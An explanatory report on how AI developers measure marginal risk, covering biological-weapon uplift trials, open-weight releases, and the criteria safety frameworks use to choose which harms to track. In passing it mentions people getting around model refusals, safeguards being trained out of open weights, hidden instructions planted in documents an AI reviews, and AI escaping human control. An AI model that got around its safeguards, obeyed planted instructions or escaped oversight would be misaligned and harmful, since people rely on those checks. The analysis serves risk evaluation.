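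### How fast a moving baseline rises

How quickly a post-AI baseline rises depends heavily on how far open models trail closed ones. A developer's safeguards can keep most people from using a closed model's dangerous ability. Once an open model has the same ability, people can download it and train its safeguards away.

Suppose the gap is six months. In January, a developer has a model that would raise the chance of an attack by 0.3 points, which is over the limit of 0.25, so it decides to wait. In July, another company publishes the weights of a model with the same ability, and the chance of an attack rises by 0.3 points anyway. When the first developer measures its model again in August, the marginal risk is close to zero and the model passes, although neither the model nor its safeguards have changed. With a gap of a year, the developer would have to wait a year. If it measured against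 a pre-AI baseline, the model would still be over the limit no matter how long the developer waited.

Open models also make the baseline hard to lower. A company can withdraw a closed model or improve its safeguards, but it can't recall copies of an open model from other people's computers. Tse and colleagues call open releases "one-directional" because a developer can open a closed model later but can't close an open one. They wrote their framework for open models that approach or match the frontier in dangerous areas.

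However, the baseline rises faster for some attackers than for others. Tse and colleagues observe that the largest open models take a lot of computing power and expertise to run and modify, so for now the risk of misuse is concentrated among people with substantial resources. A government agency might be able to use such a model the week it comes out, while a lone novice might have to wait until a smaller model can do the same things. If the developer of a closed model assumes that everyone can use the open one, it will underestimate how much its own easy-to-use product would help the novice.

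Assuming that closed models are safe can also distort the comparison. Kapoor and colleagues warn against this because people can get around a closed model's safeguards too. If they do so regularly, publishing the weights of a similar model adds less risk than one might think.

### Can marginal risk be negative?

A release has negative marginal risk if it lowers the total risk, which happens if the model helps defenders more than attackers. Kapoor and colleagues give the example of language models that improve "fuzzers", programs that feed unusual inputs into software to find its weaknesses. If a company finds and repairs a weakness first, attackers can't use it.

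Suppose the invented model also helped public health agencies detect and contain outbreaks, and that this prevented one in three of the attacks that would otherwise kill 10,000 people. The yearly chance of such an attack would be

0.6% × 2/3 = 0.4%.

The marginal risk is 0.4% − 0.5% = −0.1 percentage points compared with the current market, and 0.4% − 0.2% = +0.2 percentage points compared with a world without language models. In this example, AI as a whole has made people less safe, but releasing this model makes them slightly safer.

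A developer that claims such a benefit needs evidence for it, as it would for a safeguard. Attackers can use a new model on the day it comes out, while a hospital or public agency may take years to buy it, train staff and change procedures. Kapoor and colleagues' low estimate of marginal risk for software weaknesses depended on the assumption that defenders would continue to have better access to the tools and invest in using them.

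### Why measure a difference at all?

The best reason to use marginal risk is that it isolates the effect of a decision. The developer of the hypothetical model can decide whether to release it, but cannot control the models already on the market. If the developer withholds the model, the yearly chance of an attack will still be 0.5%. Attributing the full 0.6% to the release would overstate its effect by a factor of six.

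Critics reply that this reasoning excuses everyone. *marginal risk is bs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calls the concept "yet another excuse to keep building dangerous AI systems". It compares an AI developer to a laboratory whose security is so poor that it has a 1% chance of causing a pandemic every month.

Marginal risk gives a sensible answer in the laboratory's case. The laboratory has about an 11% chance of causing a pandemic over a year. If a second laboratory is equally careless, the chance of at least one pandemic is about 21%, so the first laboratory still adds about 10 points. The second laboratory's carelessness doesn't excuse the first's, because the risks from the two laboratories add up.

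The critics have a better case when the total risk is already very high. In the discussion of the post, a commenter imagines three developers with independent chances of 80% each. If these were chances of causing a catastrophe, the total would be

1 − 0.2³ = 99.2%.

With only two of the developers, the risk would be 96%. Each of the three could truthfully report that it adds only 3.2 percentage points, and their contributions would add up to less than 10 of the 99 points. The calculation is correct for any one developer deciding alone, but useless for deciding whether all three should continue. A regulator that could stop all three would need to know the absolute risk.

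The other argument for marginal risk is practical. Williams and colleagues, who think it is generally a sensible approach, note that a comparison can be meaningful even when the absolute probabilities are uncertain. Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *MARIA*, make a similar case for AI systems that replace an existing process. Often nobody can check either process against the right answers, because the outcomes appear too late, cost too much to find out or can never be known, but it may still be possible to compare the two processes with each other.

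Marginal risk works best as a measure for dangers that existed before AI. Koessler and colleagues prefer it for existing dangers such as cyberattacks, but not for new ones such as an AI system escaping human control. Murray and colleagues note that loss of control has no baseline in the usual sense. Without AI, the risk of losing control of an AI system is zero, so marginal risk against a no-AI baseline is the same as absolute risk and no easier to estimate.

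Even for older dangers, a developer faces part of this difficulty when it compares its result with a limit. An experiment might show that people are three times as likely to succeed at a dangerous task with the model as without it. To convert this into percentage points, the developer has to know how likely an attack was without the model. If the yearly chance was 0.02% and the model triples it, the increase is 0.04 points, well within the limit of 0.25. If the chance was 0.2%, the increase is 0.4 points, which exceeds the limit.

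## How is marginal risk measured in practice?

The most direct way to measure what a model adds is an uplift trial, in which two groups of people attempt the same task, one with the model and one without it. Uplift is how much better people do with the model than without it. The group without the model, called the control group, represents the baseline. If that group has the internet but no AI, the trial measures the model against a pre-AI baseline.

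### How an uplift trial works

Researchers recruit people who resemble the attackers they are worried about, often novices with little training in biology. They randomly assign each person to work with or without the model, so that the most capable people don't all end up in one group. Both groups do the same tasks under otherwise identical conditions, and ideally the graders don't know who had the model.

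If 10 of 100 people complete a task with the internet alone, and 20 of 100 complete it with both the internet and the model, the uplift is 10 percentage points, or a ratio of 2.

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) gives two reasons for testing people who use the model instead of testing the model on its own, which would be cheaper. First, a person can rephrase a question, correct the model's mistakes and ask for more detail, so a fixed list of questions may underestimate how much the model can help. Second, a dangerous answer from the model doesn't show that the person couldn't have found it online.

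Researchers often remove the model's safeguards for the trial, so the result measures what an attacker could gain if the safeguards failed. This is more than most users would get from the released product.

### Two trials with early models

*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) reports one of the first trials, which tested two language models from the summer of 2023 at RAND, an American research institute. Twelve teams of three researchers played attackers, and each team planned a biological attack in one of four fictional scenarios. In each scenario, one team had only the internet, and the other two each also had one of the models. The teams had seven weeks, and each person could work up to 80 hours. Eight experts then scored the plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless).

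The teams with a model scored 3.30 on average, slightly below the 3.52 of the teams without one. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.64), since chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 64% of the time. No team wrote a plan that the experts considered satisfactory. One of the models refused so many detailed questions that its users went back to searching the internet, so the trial partly measured the model's safeguards.

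One team can easily skew a comparison based on only four internet-only teams. One of the four spent the first page of its plan disputing the premise of its scenario and got the lowest score among them. Mouton and colleagues also ran three extra teams. Two had little experience of biology or language models and came last and third from last among all 15 teams. The third knew language models very well and came first, although the researchers attributed its success in biology mainly to careful reading of published papers. They concluded that a team's make-up seemed to matter more than whether it had a model.

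OpenAI ran a larger trial, with 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students, and gave half of each group GPT-4 as well as the internet. Each person answered questions about five stages of creating a biological threat, in sessions of up to five hours. GPT-4 raised the experts' average accuracy score by 0.88 points out of ten and the students' by 0.25. The experts had a special version that did not refuse dangerous questions, while the students had the ordinary one and spent some time trying to get around its refusals.

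OpenAI reported that none of these differences was statistically significant, but this depended on a correction for multiple comparisons. It compared the groups on five measures for each of five tasks, separately for experts and students, making 50 comparisons. At the usual 5% level, 50 independent comparisons have a 92% chance of producing at least one false positive if the model makes no difference. Researchers who make many comparisons therefore require stronger evidence for each one. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if it had been the only one tested.

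Walsh (2024) reports in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that critics objected to the correction. Their objection was reasonable, because OpenAI intended the trial as a "tripwire" to warn of danger and acknowledges that missing a real danger may be far worse than raising a false alarm. OpenAI could have avoided the dispute by choosing total accuracy as its main measure in advance.

### Claude Opus 4 and newer models

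Anthropic's trial of Claude Opus 4 in 2025 produced a much larger difference. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) reports that participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet resources, and the other group also had Claude without its safeguards. People with Opus 4 got much higher scores and made far fewer critical errors. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), each group had only 8 to 10 people, and the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans.

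*Claude 4*, a set of online notes about the models, reports average scores of 25% for the control group and 63% for the group with Opus 4, each plus or minus 13 points. It puts the uplift at 2.53 times, below Anthropic's limit of 2.8 for acceptable risk. For Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model, the uplift was 1.7 times.

The groups were too small to show whether the true uplift was above or below 2.8. Taking the margins at face value, the ratio could be as low as 1.3 (50/38) or as high as 6.3 (76/12). Anthropic did not treat the result as a pass and released Opus 4 with the stricter safeguards of its AI Safety Level 3. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025) quotes a statement in which the company called this step "precautionary and provisional". It was a sensible response to a result so close to the limit, because a pass would have relied on a difference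 that the trial was too small to detect.

A limit stated as a ratio can also become impossible to reach when the control group scores well. Scores can't exceed 100%, so if the control group scores above 36%, no model can reach an uplift of 2.8 times, however helpful it is. A limit in percentage points has a similar problem, but only at a much higher control score. For example, a model could still exceed a limit of 40 points if the control group scored 50%.

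These trials are uncommon. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute listed Anthropic's trial but none for six other developers, including Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI. The institute presumably looked only at recent models, since OpenAI had published its GPT-4 trial in 2024.

Anthropic has since run a trial with Claude Mythos Preview, a model from 2026. *Section 2*, an outside summary of the company's evaluations, reports average scores from 0.27 for the control group to 0.68 for a version of the model that could carry out tasks with some independence. The highest score is about 2.5 times the lowest, almost the same ratio as for Opus 4. The two ratios are hard to compare, because the new trial was about virology and the old one was about acquiring a weapon. A fairer comparison is within the new trial, where people with Mythos Preview made 4.3 critical errors on average and people with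 the older Opus 4.6 made 6.6.

### A trial in a real laboratory

In all of these trials, people wrote plans or answered questions. An attacker would also have to do the laboratory work, where much depends on skills that are hard to put into words. In 2024, Anthropic ran a small laboratory pilot in which eight people did basic tasks. It found no sign of uplift, but everyone, including those with only the internet, did surprisingly well, so there was little room for the model to help.

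*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest laboratory trial so far. In the summer of 2025, 153 novices took part in 39 four-hour laboratory sessions over eight weeks. They worked alone on five tasks that represented parts of the process of making a virus. The researchers gave about half of them the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and gave the rest only the internet. The graders did not know which group a sample came from.

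The main measure was whether people completed a sequence of three of the tasks. Of the 77 people with models, 4 succeeded (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without them (6.6%). The models clearly did not make novices competent at virology, but the group with models did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. More of its members also reached each of 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked.

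Hong and colleagues then pooled the results of all the tasks in an unplanned analysis. They estimated that models make success at a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The models could therefore moderately reduce the likelihood of success or more than double it. They calculated an 86% probability that the models help at least a little.

Participants were not very impressed with the models. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource. Over the eight weeks, participants with access to the models came to see them as less helpful, while those without access became more convinced that they were missing out.

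*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found a very different result for work done at a computer. Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices without them (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). The two studies used models of roughly the same generation, so the difference in tasks probably explains much of the gap. In the laboratory, models often gave wrong details, and novices may not have known enough to notice. Novices also have to learn to handle cells and equipment, which a video may teach better than text.

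Neither study measured the most a model can contribute. Zhang and colleagues found that models working alone often did better than novices using them, so a more skilled user might gain more. Hong and colleagues warn that their result is not an estimate of the worst case. The models in their trial are now more than a year old, and nobody appears to have published a comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models.

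### When "no significant difference" becomes "no risk"

A trial can easily miss a real effect if it has few participants or if few of them succeed. Hong and colleagues planned for 19% of the control group and 40% of the group with models to complete the sequence, and a survey of experts and skilled forecasters predicted 12% and 27%. At the low success rates they observed, a trial of this size has only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

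People often treat a statistically insignificant result as proof of safety. RAND's summary of its 2024 study states that the models "did not measurably change the risk of such an attack". According to Walsh, RAND also announced that language models "do not increase the risk of a biological weapons attack". The second statement is much stronger than the evidence from twelve written plans can support. Walsh points out that the same difference in scores could have been statistically significant with many more participants.

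Reporting the largest uplift consistent with the data would be more informative. In the laboratory trial, that was about 2.6 times for a typical task. This would reassure a developer that could accept a tripling, but one that could accept only a doubling would need more evidence.

RAND has since published the opposite view. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue that flawed assessments create a false sense of security, partly because they overestimate how much hands-on skill an attacker needs. They had long conversations with three models from 2024 and judged that the models could already guide a motivated person through making a virus. This is a reason to doubt the null results, but it doesn't measure uplift, because there was no control group to show how far the same person would have got with textbooks and a search engine.

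Larger trials would settle more of this, but they are slow and expensive. According to *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), getting ethical approval, running the experiments and interpreting the results could take weeks to months, and most participants would probably be college students, who tend to be motivated and familiar with AI. A more varied group would be more realistic but would have to be much larger. Researchers have begun to write common rules for these trials. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), for example, cites medicine's standards for planning and reporting experiments.

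### Control groups that already use AI

Search engines now often show an AI-written answer above the list of websites. If the control group can read these answers, it has some access to AI, so the trial will underestimate uplift relative to a pre-AI baseline.

In the earlier example, 10% of people succeed without AI and 20% with it. If half of the control group gets equally good help from AI answers in a search engine, the control group's success rate rises to 15%. The measured ratio then falls from 2 to 1.33, even though the model is as helpful as before.

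Researchers have tried various ways to keep control groups from using AI. OpenAI told its control group that anyone who used generative AI, including the AI features of search engines, would be disqualified. Hong and colleagues blocked AI tools on participants' devices and on the network. Four of the 76 people in the control group still admitted to occasional use, but excluding them did not change the conclusions. Zhang and colleagues told people to use Google's "Web" tab, which leaves out the AI summary. They tracked model use on their own platform but could not rule out use elsewhere.

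Whether the control group should have access to AI depends on the baseline. If a developer wants to know what its model adds to today's market, the control group should have the AI tools that people already use. Blocking them would make the uplift look too large. But if the control group has AI search, it is wrong to describe the result as uplift over the internet alone.

### How OpenAI decided to release gpt-oss

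Trials with people take a long time, so developers often compare models' test scores instead. OpenAI did this before it released gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models, in August 2025. It expected some people to retrain the models for harmful purposes, so Wallace, Watkins and colleagues first trained gpt-oss to be as capable as possible at tasks related to biological threats and hacking (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025).

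OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) sets out the two questions that the company then asked about the larger model.

1. Could attackers raise it to the "High" capability threshold for biological and chemical weapons or for cyberattacks?
2. Would its release significantly advance the biological abilities of open models?

OpenAI's internal safety group answered no to the first question. The retrained model did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that was itself below the "High" threshold. For the second question, the company gave the same biology tests to other open models, and on most tests at least one already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add slightly to the biological abilities of open models but would not advance them substantially. They reported that these findings contributed to the decision to release.

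Only the second question is about marginal risk, with other open models as a post-AI baseline. The answer to the first would have been the same if gpt-oss had been the only open model. Both answers favoured release, so the case doesn't show what OpenAI would have done if they had conflicted. They would have conflicted if gpt-oss had reached "High" after another open model had already done so, because the threshold would have counted against release and the marginal comparison in favour of it.

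OpenAI observed similar scores on most tests and inferred that attackers would gain little. This is plausible if attackers can retrain and run the older models just as easily. However, gpt-oss was ahead on some tests, and an attacker might lack exactly the ability that one of them measures. The comparison also doesn't show how much open models as a group help an attacker, because it didn't test what people could do without one. The result depends on the training methods of 2025, but the weights will remain public for as long as anyone keeps a copy.

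Anthropic has been more wary of a similar comparison. Claude Opus 4 scored 0.45 on one test of unusual biological knowledge, and the older Claude Sonnet 3.7 scored 0.41. Anthropic treated the similar scores as only weak evidence of safety in its report on the Claude 4 models, because comparing a new model with an older one can have a "frog-boiling effect" in which gradual changes hide the crossing of an important threshold.

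### Comparing two systems without knowing the risk of either

In October 2025, Chen and colleagues introduced MARIA, a method for comparing an AI system with the process it would replace. They treat risk as nine separate components, including reliability, security, fairness and cost, and look for the change in each.

An organisation gives both systems the same inputs and can compare them in three ways. It can measure their predictability, for example by checking whether each system gives the same answer to a reworded question. It can compare their capability, such as how well and how quickly they do the job. Or it can have them compete in simple games, for instance to see which one persuades the other. One system ranks above another only if it is at least as good on every chosen measure and better on at least one. Otherwise, the organisation records that it cannot rank them.

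Chen and colleagues tried the first parts of the method on the review of written applications. Normally, two people score each application from 1 to 5, and a third steps in if the scores are too far apart. In the new process, an AI system replaces one of the two. The AI was about as consistent as the human reviewers when it repeated its work, but it agreed with them less than they agreed with each other. There were signs that it favoured large companies. The new process was faster, but it had new weaknesses, such as the risk that applications would contain hidden instructions to the AI. Because some results were better and others worse, the rule would probably not rank either process above the other.

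This method is useful to an organisation that already trusts its process. It can find where the AI behaves differently and have people check those cases, without first establishing the correct score for every application. But the method assumes that the risk from the existing process is tolerable, and that the AI creates no new kind of risk that would overwhelm the existing safeguards. Neither assumption is safe for a frontier model that might help somebody make a weapon. The old model may already be too dangerous, even if the new one is no worse.

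Small differences are also easy to overinterpret. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* reports a 0.2% drop in inconsistent decisions in its test of contract bids. If each of the 200 cases counted once, that drop is less than half a case.

### From uplift to risk

An uplift trial measures success at a task, not the risk of an attack. To estimate that risk from the trial's results, a developer also needs to know how many people would attempt an attack, how often they would succeed without the model, and what would happen after the step that the trial tested.

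The invented model from the earlier sections shows how much depends on these numbers. Suppose that, without language models, 20 people a year try to grow a dangerous virus, each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, and one in ten of those who succeed manages to release it. The yearly chance of an attack is then

20 × 1/1,000 × 1/10 = 0.2%.

Now suppose the model multiplies the chance of growing the virus by the ratio from the laboratory trial. The increase is still at most 0.25 percentage points.

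| Uplift (from the laboratory trial; all other figures invented) | Yearly chance of an attack | Change | Within the limit of 0.25? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.74 (lower end of the interval) | 0.15% | −0.05 points | Yes |
| 1.42 (central estimate) | 0.28% | +0.08 points | Yes |
| 2.62 (upper end of the interval) | 0.52% | +0.32 points | No |

Even if the invented figures were known exactly, the largest laboratory trial so far could not show whether this model is within the limit.

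The other figures are also uncertain. If easy access to a helpful assistant raised the number of people attempting an attack from 20 to 40 a year, the chance of an attack would rise to 0.57% at the central estimate. That increase of 0.37 percentage points would be over the limit, and most of it would come from the extra attempts. No trial can measure how many more people would try, because the researchers decide who takes part. If safeguards stopped nine out of ten attackers from getting the model's help, and the number of attackers stayed at 20, the increase would be less than 0.01 percentage points.

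Multiplying the uplift from separate tasks can also overstate the combined uplift. If each of three tasks had an uplift of 1.42 and success at each was independent of the others, the uplift for completing all three would be 1.42³, or about 2.9. Hong and colleagues estimated only 1.32 for their three-task sequence. One possible reason is that the same capable people tend to succeed at every task, with or without a model.

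The tested task may also not be the step that stops most attackers. Hong and colleagues provided a fully equipped laboratory, which an attacker would first have to find or build. OpenAI found during its trial that dangerous biological information was easier to find online than it had expected, yet biological attacks remain rare. Mouton and colleagues cite a database that lists only 36 among 209,706 terrorist attacks over 50 years, or about 1 in 5,800. A model that doubles the quality of written plans may hardly change the number of attacks if the main obstacle is access to a laboratory, but it could change that number a great deal if the obstacle is knowing what to do once inside.

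## Which harms do developers count as risks, and which drop out?

Uplift trials can only measure harms that someone has decided to test for, so safety frameworks include criteria for choosing which harms to track. If a harm doesn't meet these criteria, the framework sets no capability threshold for it and requires no test, and the developer may never learn whether its model makes that harm more likely.

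OpenAI and Meta publish the most explicit rules. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) appears to still be in force at the end of 2026. In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it would "evolve" the framework. Two weeks later, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the company used the framework to classify a new model, Astra, as "Critical" for cybersecurity. In April 2026, Meta replaced its Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 with the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which uses a different main test for whether a model is dangerous.

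### OpenAI's five criteria

OpenAI sets thresholds for an ability only if the risk it creates is plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and either instantaneous or irremediable. Three areas currently qualify: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (AI that speeds up AI research).

OpenAI counts a risk as plausible if someone can identify a causal path from frontier AI to severe harm. This excludes dangers that nobody can describe yet. For example, if thousands of companies let similar AI agents buy and sell for them, markets might fail in a way that no economist has worked out. Kaplan and Garrick would have put such a danger in their category of "other" accidents and tried to estimate its probability. OpenAI's tracked risks include no such category.

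In April 2025, OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological weapons to its "Research Categories", which it studies without setting thresholds. The main reason seems to be that the risk from nuclear weapons is hard to measure. Much of the expertise needed to build one is classified, so OpenAI cannot fully study how much a model would help. OpenAI also points to physical obstacles, such as getting fissile material.

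How hard a harm is to measure has no bearing on how likely or how bad it is, though it is reasonable to want a test before setting a threshold. Device makers who follow ISO 14971 usually assume the worst when they cannot estimate the probability of a serious harm. OpenAI does this too for risks already on its list, adding safeguards when it is unsure about a model. According to its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document from May 2026, the company has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out. But it leaves a whole category of harm off the main list when it is unsure how to measure it.

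OpenAI's definition of severe harm requires thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, so an attack on a town's water supply that killed 300 people would not qualify. OpenAI set the threshold this high so that the worst risks would get attention in proportion to their size. The same attack would count under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which includes risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident.

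An outcome is net new if nobody could bring it about without frontier AI, using existing tools such as those available in 2021. A ransomware attack on a hospital by a skilled gang is not net new, because gangs were already doing this before 2021. However, OpenAI's wording also counts outcomes that were previously impossible at that scale, for that attacker or at that cost. The same attack could therefore be described as criminals extorting money from hospitals, which is not new, or as two teenagers extorting money from 500 hospitals in a weekend, which would be. A developer can include or exclude many outcomes by choosing how much detail to put in the description.

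The last criterion covers harms that are immediate or that nobody could feasibly put right. It excludes damage that builds up slowly and can still be repaired. For example, if hospitals relied on AI to read scans, doctors might lose the skill over ten years. Patients might suffer, but hospitals could notice the decline and retrain their staff. A slow harm still counts if it is irreversible, and OpenAI gives irreversibility as one of its reasons for tracking self-improvement.

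This criterion is sensible because if a harm is slow and reversible, a developer can release the model, watch what happens and correct its mistakes. It may not get that chance with an engineered virus. But slow harms are easy to overlook, and by the time somebody notices one, people may depend on the product too much to give it up.

### Meta drops "uniquely enable"

Meta's 2025 framework asked mainly whether a model would "uniquely enable" an attack or another route to catastrophe, meaning that the model would be an "essential controlling factor" in the outcome. This test is very demanding, because a model is not essential if attackers have any other way to succeed.

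A test of whether a model is essential to a harm can miss risk when two models can do the same thing. Suppose two companies release models that can each guide a novice through growing a virus. The yearly chance of an attack is 0.2% with neither model and 0.5% with either or both. If one company withdraws its model, attackers switch to the other and the chance stays at 0.5%. Neither model is essential, so neither fails the test, even though together they have raised the chance by 0.3 percentage points.

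Under the 2026 framework, the test is instead whether a model could "substantially contribute" to a catastrophe, which means being a "material factor" in it. Both models in the example would meet this test. Meta kept "uniquely enable" only as one route to its highest tier, "Critical", and only for risks it cannot mitigate in the planned deployment. That route also covers new catastrophic risks whose probability or severity Meta cannot adequately estimate, so uncertainty makes the rules stricter in this case.

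Meta made it easier for a model to reach the upper tiers, but it also relaxed its response when a model reaches them. According to the framework's change log, the response to "Critical" went from "Stop" to "Develop with Mitigations", and the response to "High" from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations". Help Net Security's *Meta outlines Muse Wonder safeguards for AI agents acting on your behalf* (2026) reports that Meta could not rule out that its Muse Wonder model, without safeguards, had reached the "High" threshold for chemical and biological misuse. Meta judged the residual risk to be moderate or lower and made the model available.

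"Material" is vague, and Meta ties it to numbers only indirectly. In cybersecurity, for example, Meta first tests a model on simple hacking puzzles. If the model gets ten attempts at each puzzle and still solves fewer than 75% in every category, Meta concludes that it does not exceed the "moderate or lower" tier. A model that does better must attempt more realistic attacks, such as breaking into a company-sized network without setting off any alarms. These are sensible tests of ability, but they set no threshold for how much a model must raise the probability of a catastrophe before Meta calls its contribution substantial.

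Meta chooses which risks to track with four criteria that closely resemble OpenAI's, and OpenAI acknowledges that Meta's earlier framework partly informed its own. Meta does not list measurability as a separate criterion, but its definition of "plausible" requires a scenario that somebody can simulate, which has much the same effect. Meta's list of catastrophic outcomes includes very large-scale scams, a category OpenAI does not have. In these scams, AI picks the victims, gains their trust over many conversations and moves the money, at far lower cost than would be possible without frontier AI. Scams existed long before AI, so Meta could only include them by making scale and cost part of the description.

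### How other developers define the risks they track

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, defined catastrophe as large-scale devastation that an AI model directly causes and that would not have occurred without the model. The second condition has the same weakness as "uniquely enable", because the world without the model might contain a rival's model that is just as dangerous.

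Anthropic later compared its models with a fixed 2023 baseline when it first assessed them. This solves the problem of the two models, because a model that can guide a novice through growing a virus does far more than the tools of 2023 could, whether or not a rival sells something similar. The change also lets a developer ask whether people can now do something they could not do in 2023, which it can test before release, instead of whether a particular disaster would have happened anyway.

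The other large developers use looser wording. Google DeepMind's framework of September 2025 covers abilities that could lead to additional expected harm on a severe scale. Microsoft's covers threats to national security and large-scale threats to public safety. Amazon looks for material uplift beyond what existing tools and public research provide. xAI's 2025 framework focuses on weapons of mass destruction and attacks on critical infrastructure that could cause more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. The attack on the water supply that killed 300 people would therefore meet xAI's threshold but not OpenAI's.

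The table lists these definitions with their baselines. The baselines for Anthropic's 2025 policy, Microsoft and Amazon come from the Frontier Model Forum's June 2025 comparison, and some of these companies have since revised their frameworks.

| Developer and version | What counts as a risk | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Severe harm that meets all five criteria | Tools of 2021 for biology and chemistry, researchers' work in 2024 for self-improvement |
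| Meta, April 2026 | A catastrophe to which the model could substantially contribute | No general-purpose AI when choosing risks, but existing AI models in uplift studies |
| Anthropic, 2023 | Devastation that would not have occurred without the model | The world without the model, with no date |
| Anthropic, 2025 | Abilities that reach a capability threshold | Tools of 2023 |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Abilities that could add expected harm on a severe scale | No date in the definition |
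| Microsoft, 2025 | Threats to national security and large-scale public safety | Tools available now, including open-weight models |
| Amazon, 2025 | Material uplift towards severe public harm | Existing tools and public research |
| xAI, 2025 | More than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage | Mostly scores on benchmarks |

Some developers use more than one baseline in the same document. Meta decides whether a harm is net new by imagining a world without general-purpose AI, but it defines an uplift study as a comparison with people who have textbooks, the internet "and existing AI models". Meta could therefore list a danger because AI made it possible, then find that a new model provides no uplift because older models already help just as much.

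OpenAI's thresholds have a similar inconsistency. Its "High" threshold for biology uses the tools of 2021 as a baseline, so other companies' releases cannot affect it. Its "High" threshold for cybersecurity depends on whether the model removes "existing bottlenecks" to larger attacks, but gives no year. If another company's model has already removed a bottleneck, it is unclear whether that bottleneck still counts as "existing".

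### How persuasion left OpenAI's framework

In December 2023, OpenAI introduced the first version of its framework, which included persuasion among the tracked dangers (OpenAI, 2023). A model would reach the "Critical" level for persuasion if its content could convince almost anyone to act on a belief that went against their own interests. OpenAI removed the category in April 2025.

OpenAI gave several reasons for excluding persuasion risks from its framework. It already prohibits people from using its products to manipulate political views, and it investigates misuse such as influence operations (organised, covert campaigns to sway public opinion). It argued that many of the problems need society-wide solutions, and mentioned its support for state laws and technical standards that help people tell where a picture or video came from. It also wrote that the framework is for severe harms and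 that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion".

OpenAI did not specify which of the five criteria persuasion fails. Its reference to the definition of severe harm suggests that severity was the main problem. A manipulated election does not directly kill thousands of people, though it might bring to power a government that does. Persuasion could also fail the test for net new harms, because propaganda is old, or the requirement that harm be immediate or irreversible, because opinions usually change slowly and can change back. Measurability is unlikely to be the problem, since OpenAI had already set risk levels for persuasion.

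The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found the argument "entirely unpersuasive". He accepted that society has to deal with many aspects of persuasion, but argued that if a model could talk almost anyone into almost anything, society could not cope, even with advance warning. He added that the point of such a framework is to track risks long before they become problems.

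This is a good objection to OpenAI's reasons, which fit today's influence operations much better than the extreme case in its 2023 threshold. OpenAI did not claim that the extreme case is impossible, though it could have argued that even the best advertising campaigns leave most people unmoved. That argument would have ruled out persuasion for lack of a plausible path to harm.

Later evidence is less favourable to the exclusion. In June 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues published *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, a preprint from the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. They found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real-money donations.

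The finding bears mostly on whether the harm is net new. A campaign that wanted a million skilled, personal conversations used to need a huge number of canvassers. If a model is better at this than professionals and can hold many conversations at once, far smaller groups can run such a campaign. Hackenburg and colleagues also showed that researchers can measure persuasion against a demanding human baseline, but they did not show that the harm would be severe. Giving to charity hurts nobody, and persuading people to donate is very different from getting them to act against their own interests.

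Other developers did not follow OpenAI when it dropped persuasion from its framework in April 2025. In September 2025, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its own framework to cover models that could systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations.

OpenAI returned to the subject in May 2026, when it published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how it meets new legal requirements. The document lists four categories of risk, one of which is harmful manipulation, including influence operations and election interference. For each of the other three, a table describes three tiers of danger. For manipulation, OpenAI states only that its approach "remains exploratory" and that monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. OpenAI (2026) also describes the *Preparedness Framework*, which still omits persuasion, as the foundation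 for managing the most serious risks. OpenAI therefore now lists manipulation as a risk but has not published a level of ability at which it would act.

### Which kinds of harm tend to drop out?

Like persuasion, some other harms are likely to drop out of a framework that compares the world with a baseline, either because they add nothing to the baseline or because the comparison fails to detect them.

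| Kind of harm | Example | Is it net new? | What a marginal-risk estimate is likely to include |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already possible | Fraud by email | Usually not | Only the increase |
| Builds up slowly | Doctors lose the skill to read scans | Perhaps | Very little, because trials are short |
| Has several sufficient causes | Two models can each guide the same attack | Yes, if the baseline excludes AI | Nothing, if the baseline includes the other model |
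| Grows with the number of users | Wrong medical advice | Usually not | Very little, because the effect on each person is tiny |
| New in kind | An AI system escapes human control | Yes | All of it |

The first row shows that "net new" and "marginal risk" are different ideas, although both rely on a baseline. An old harm counts towards marginal risk to the extent that the model increases it. "Net new" is a yes-or-no test, so an old harm that fails it is not counted, however much the model adds to it.

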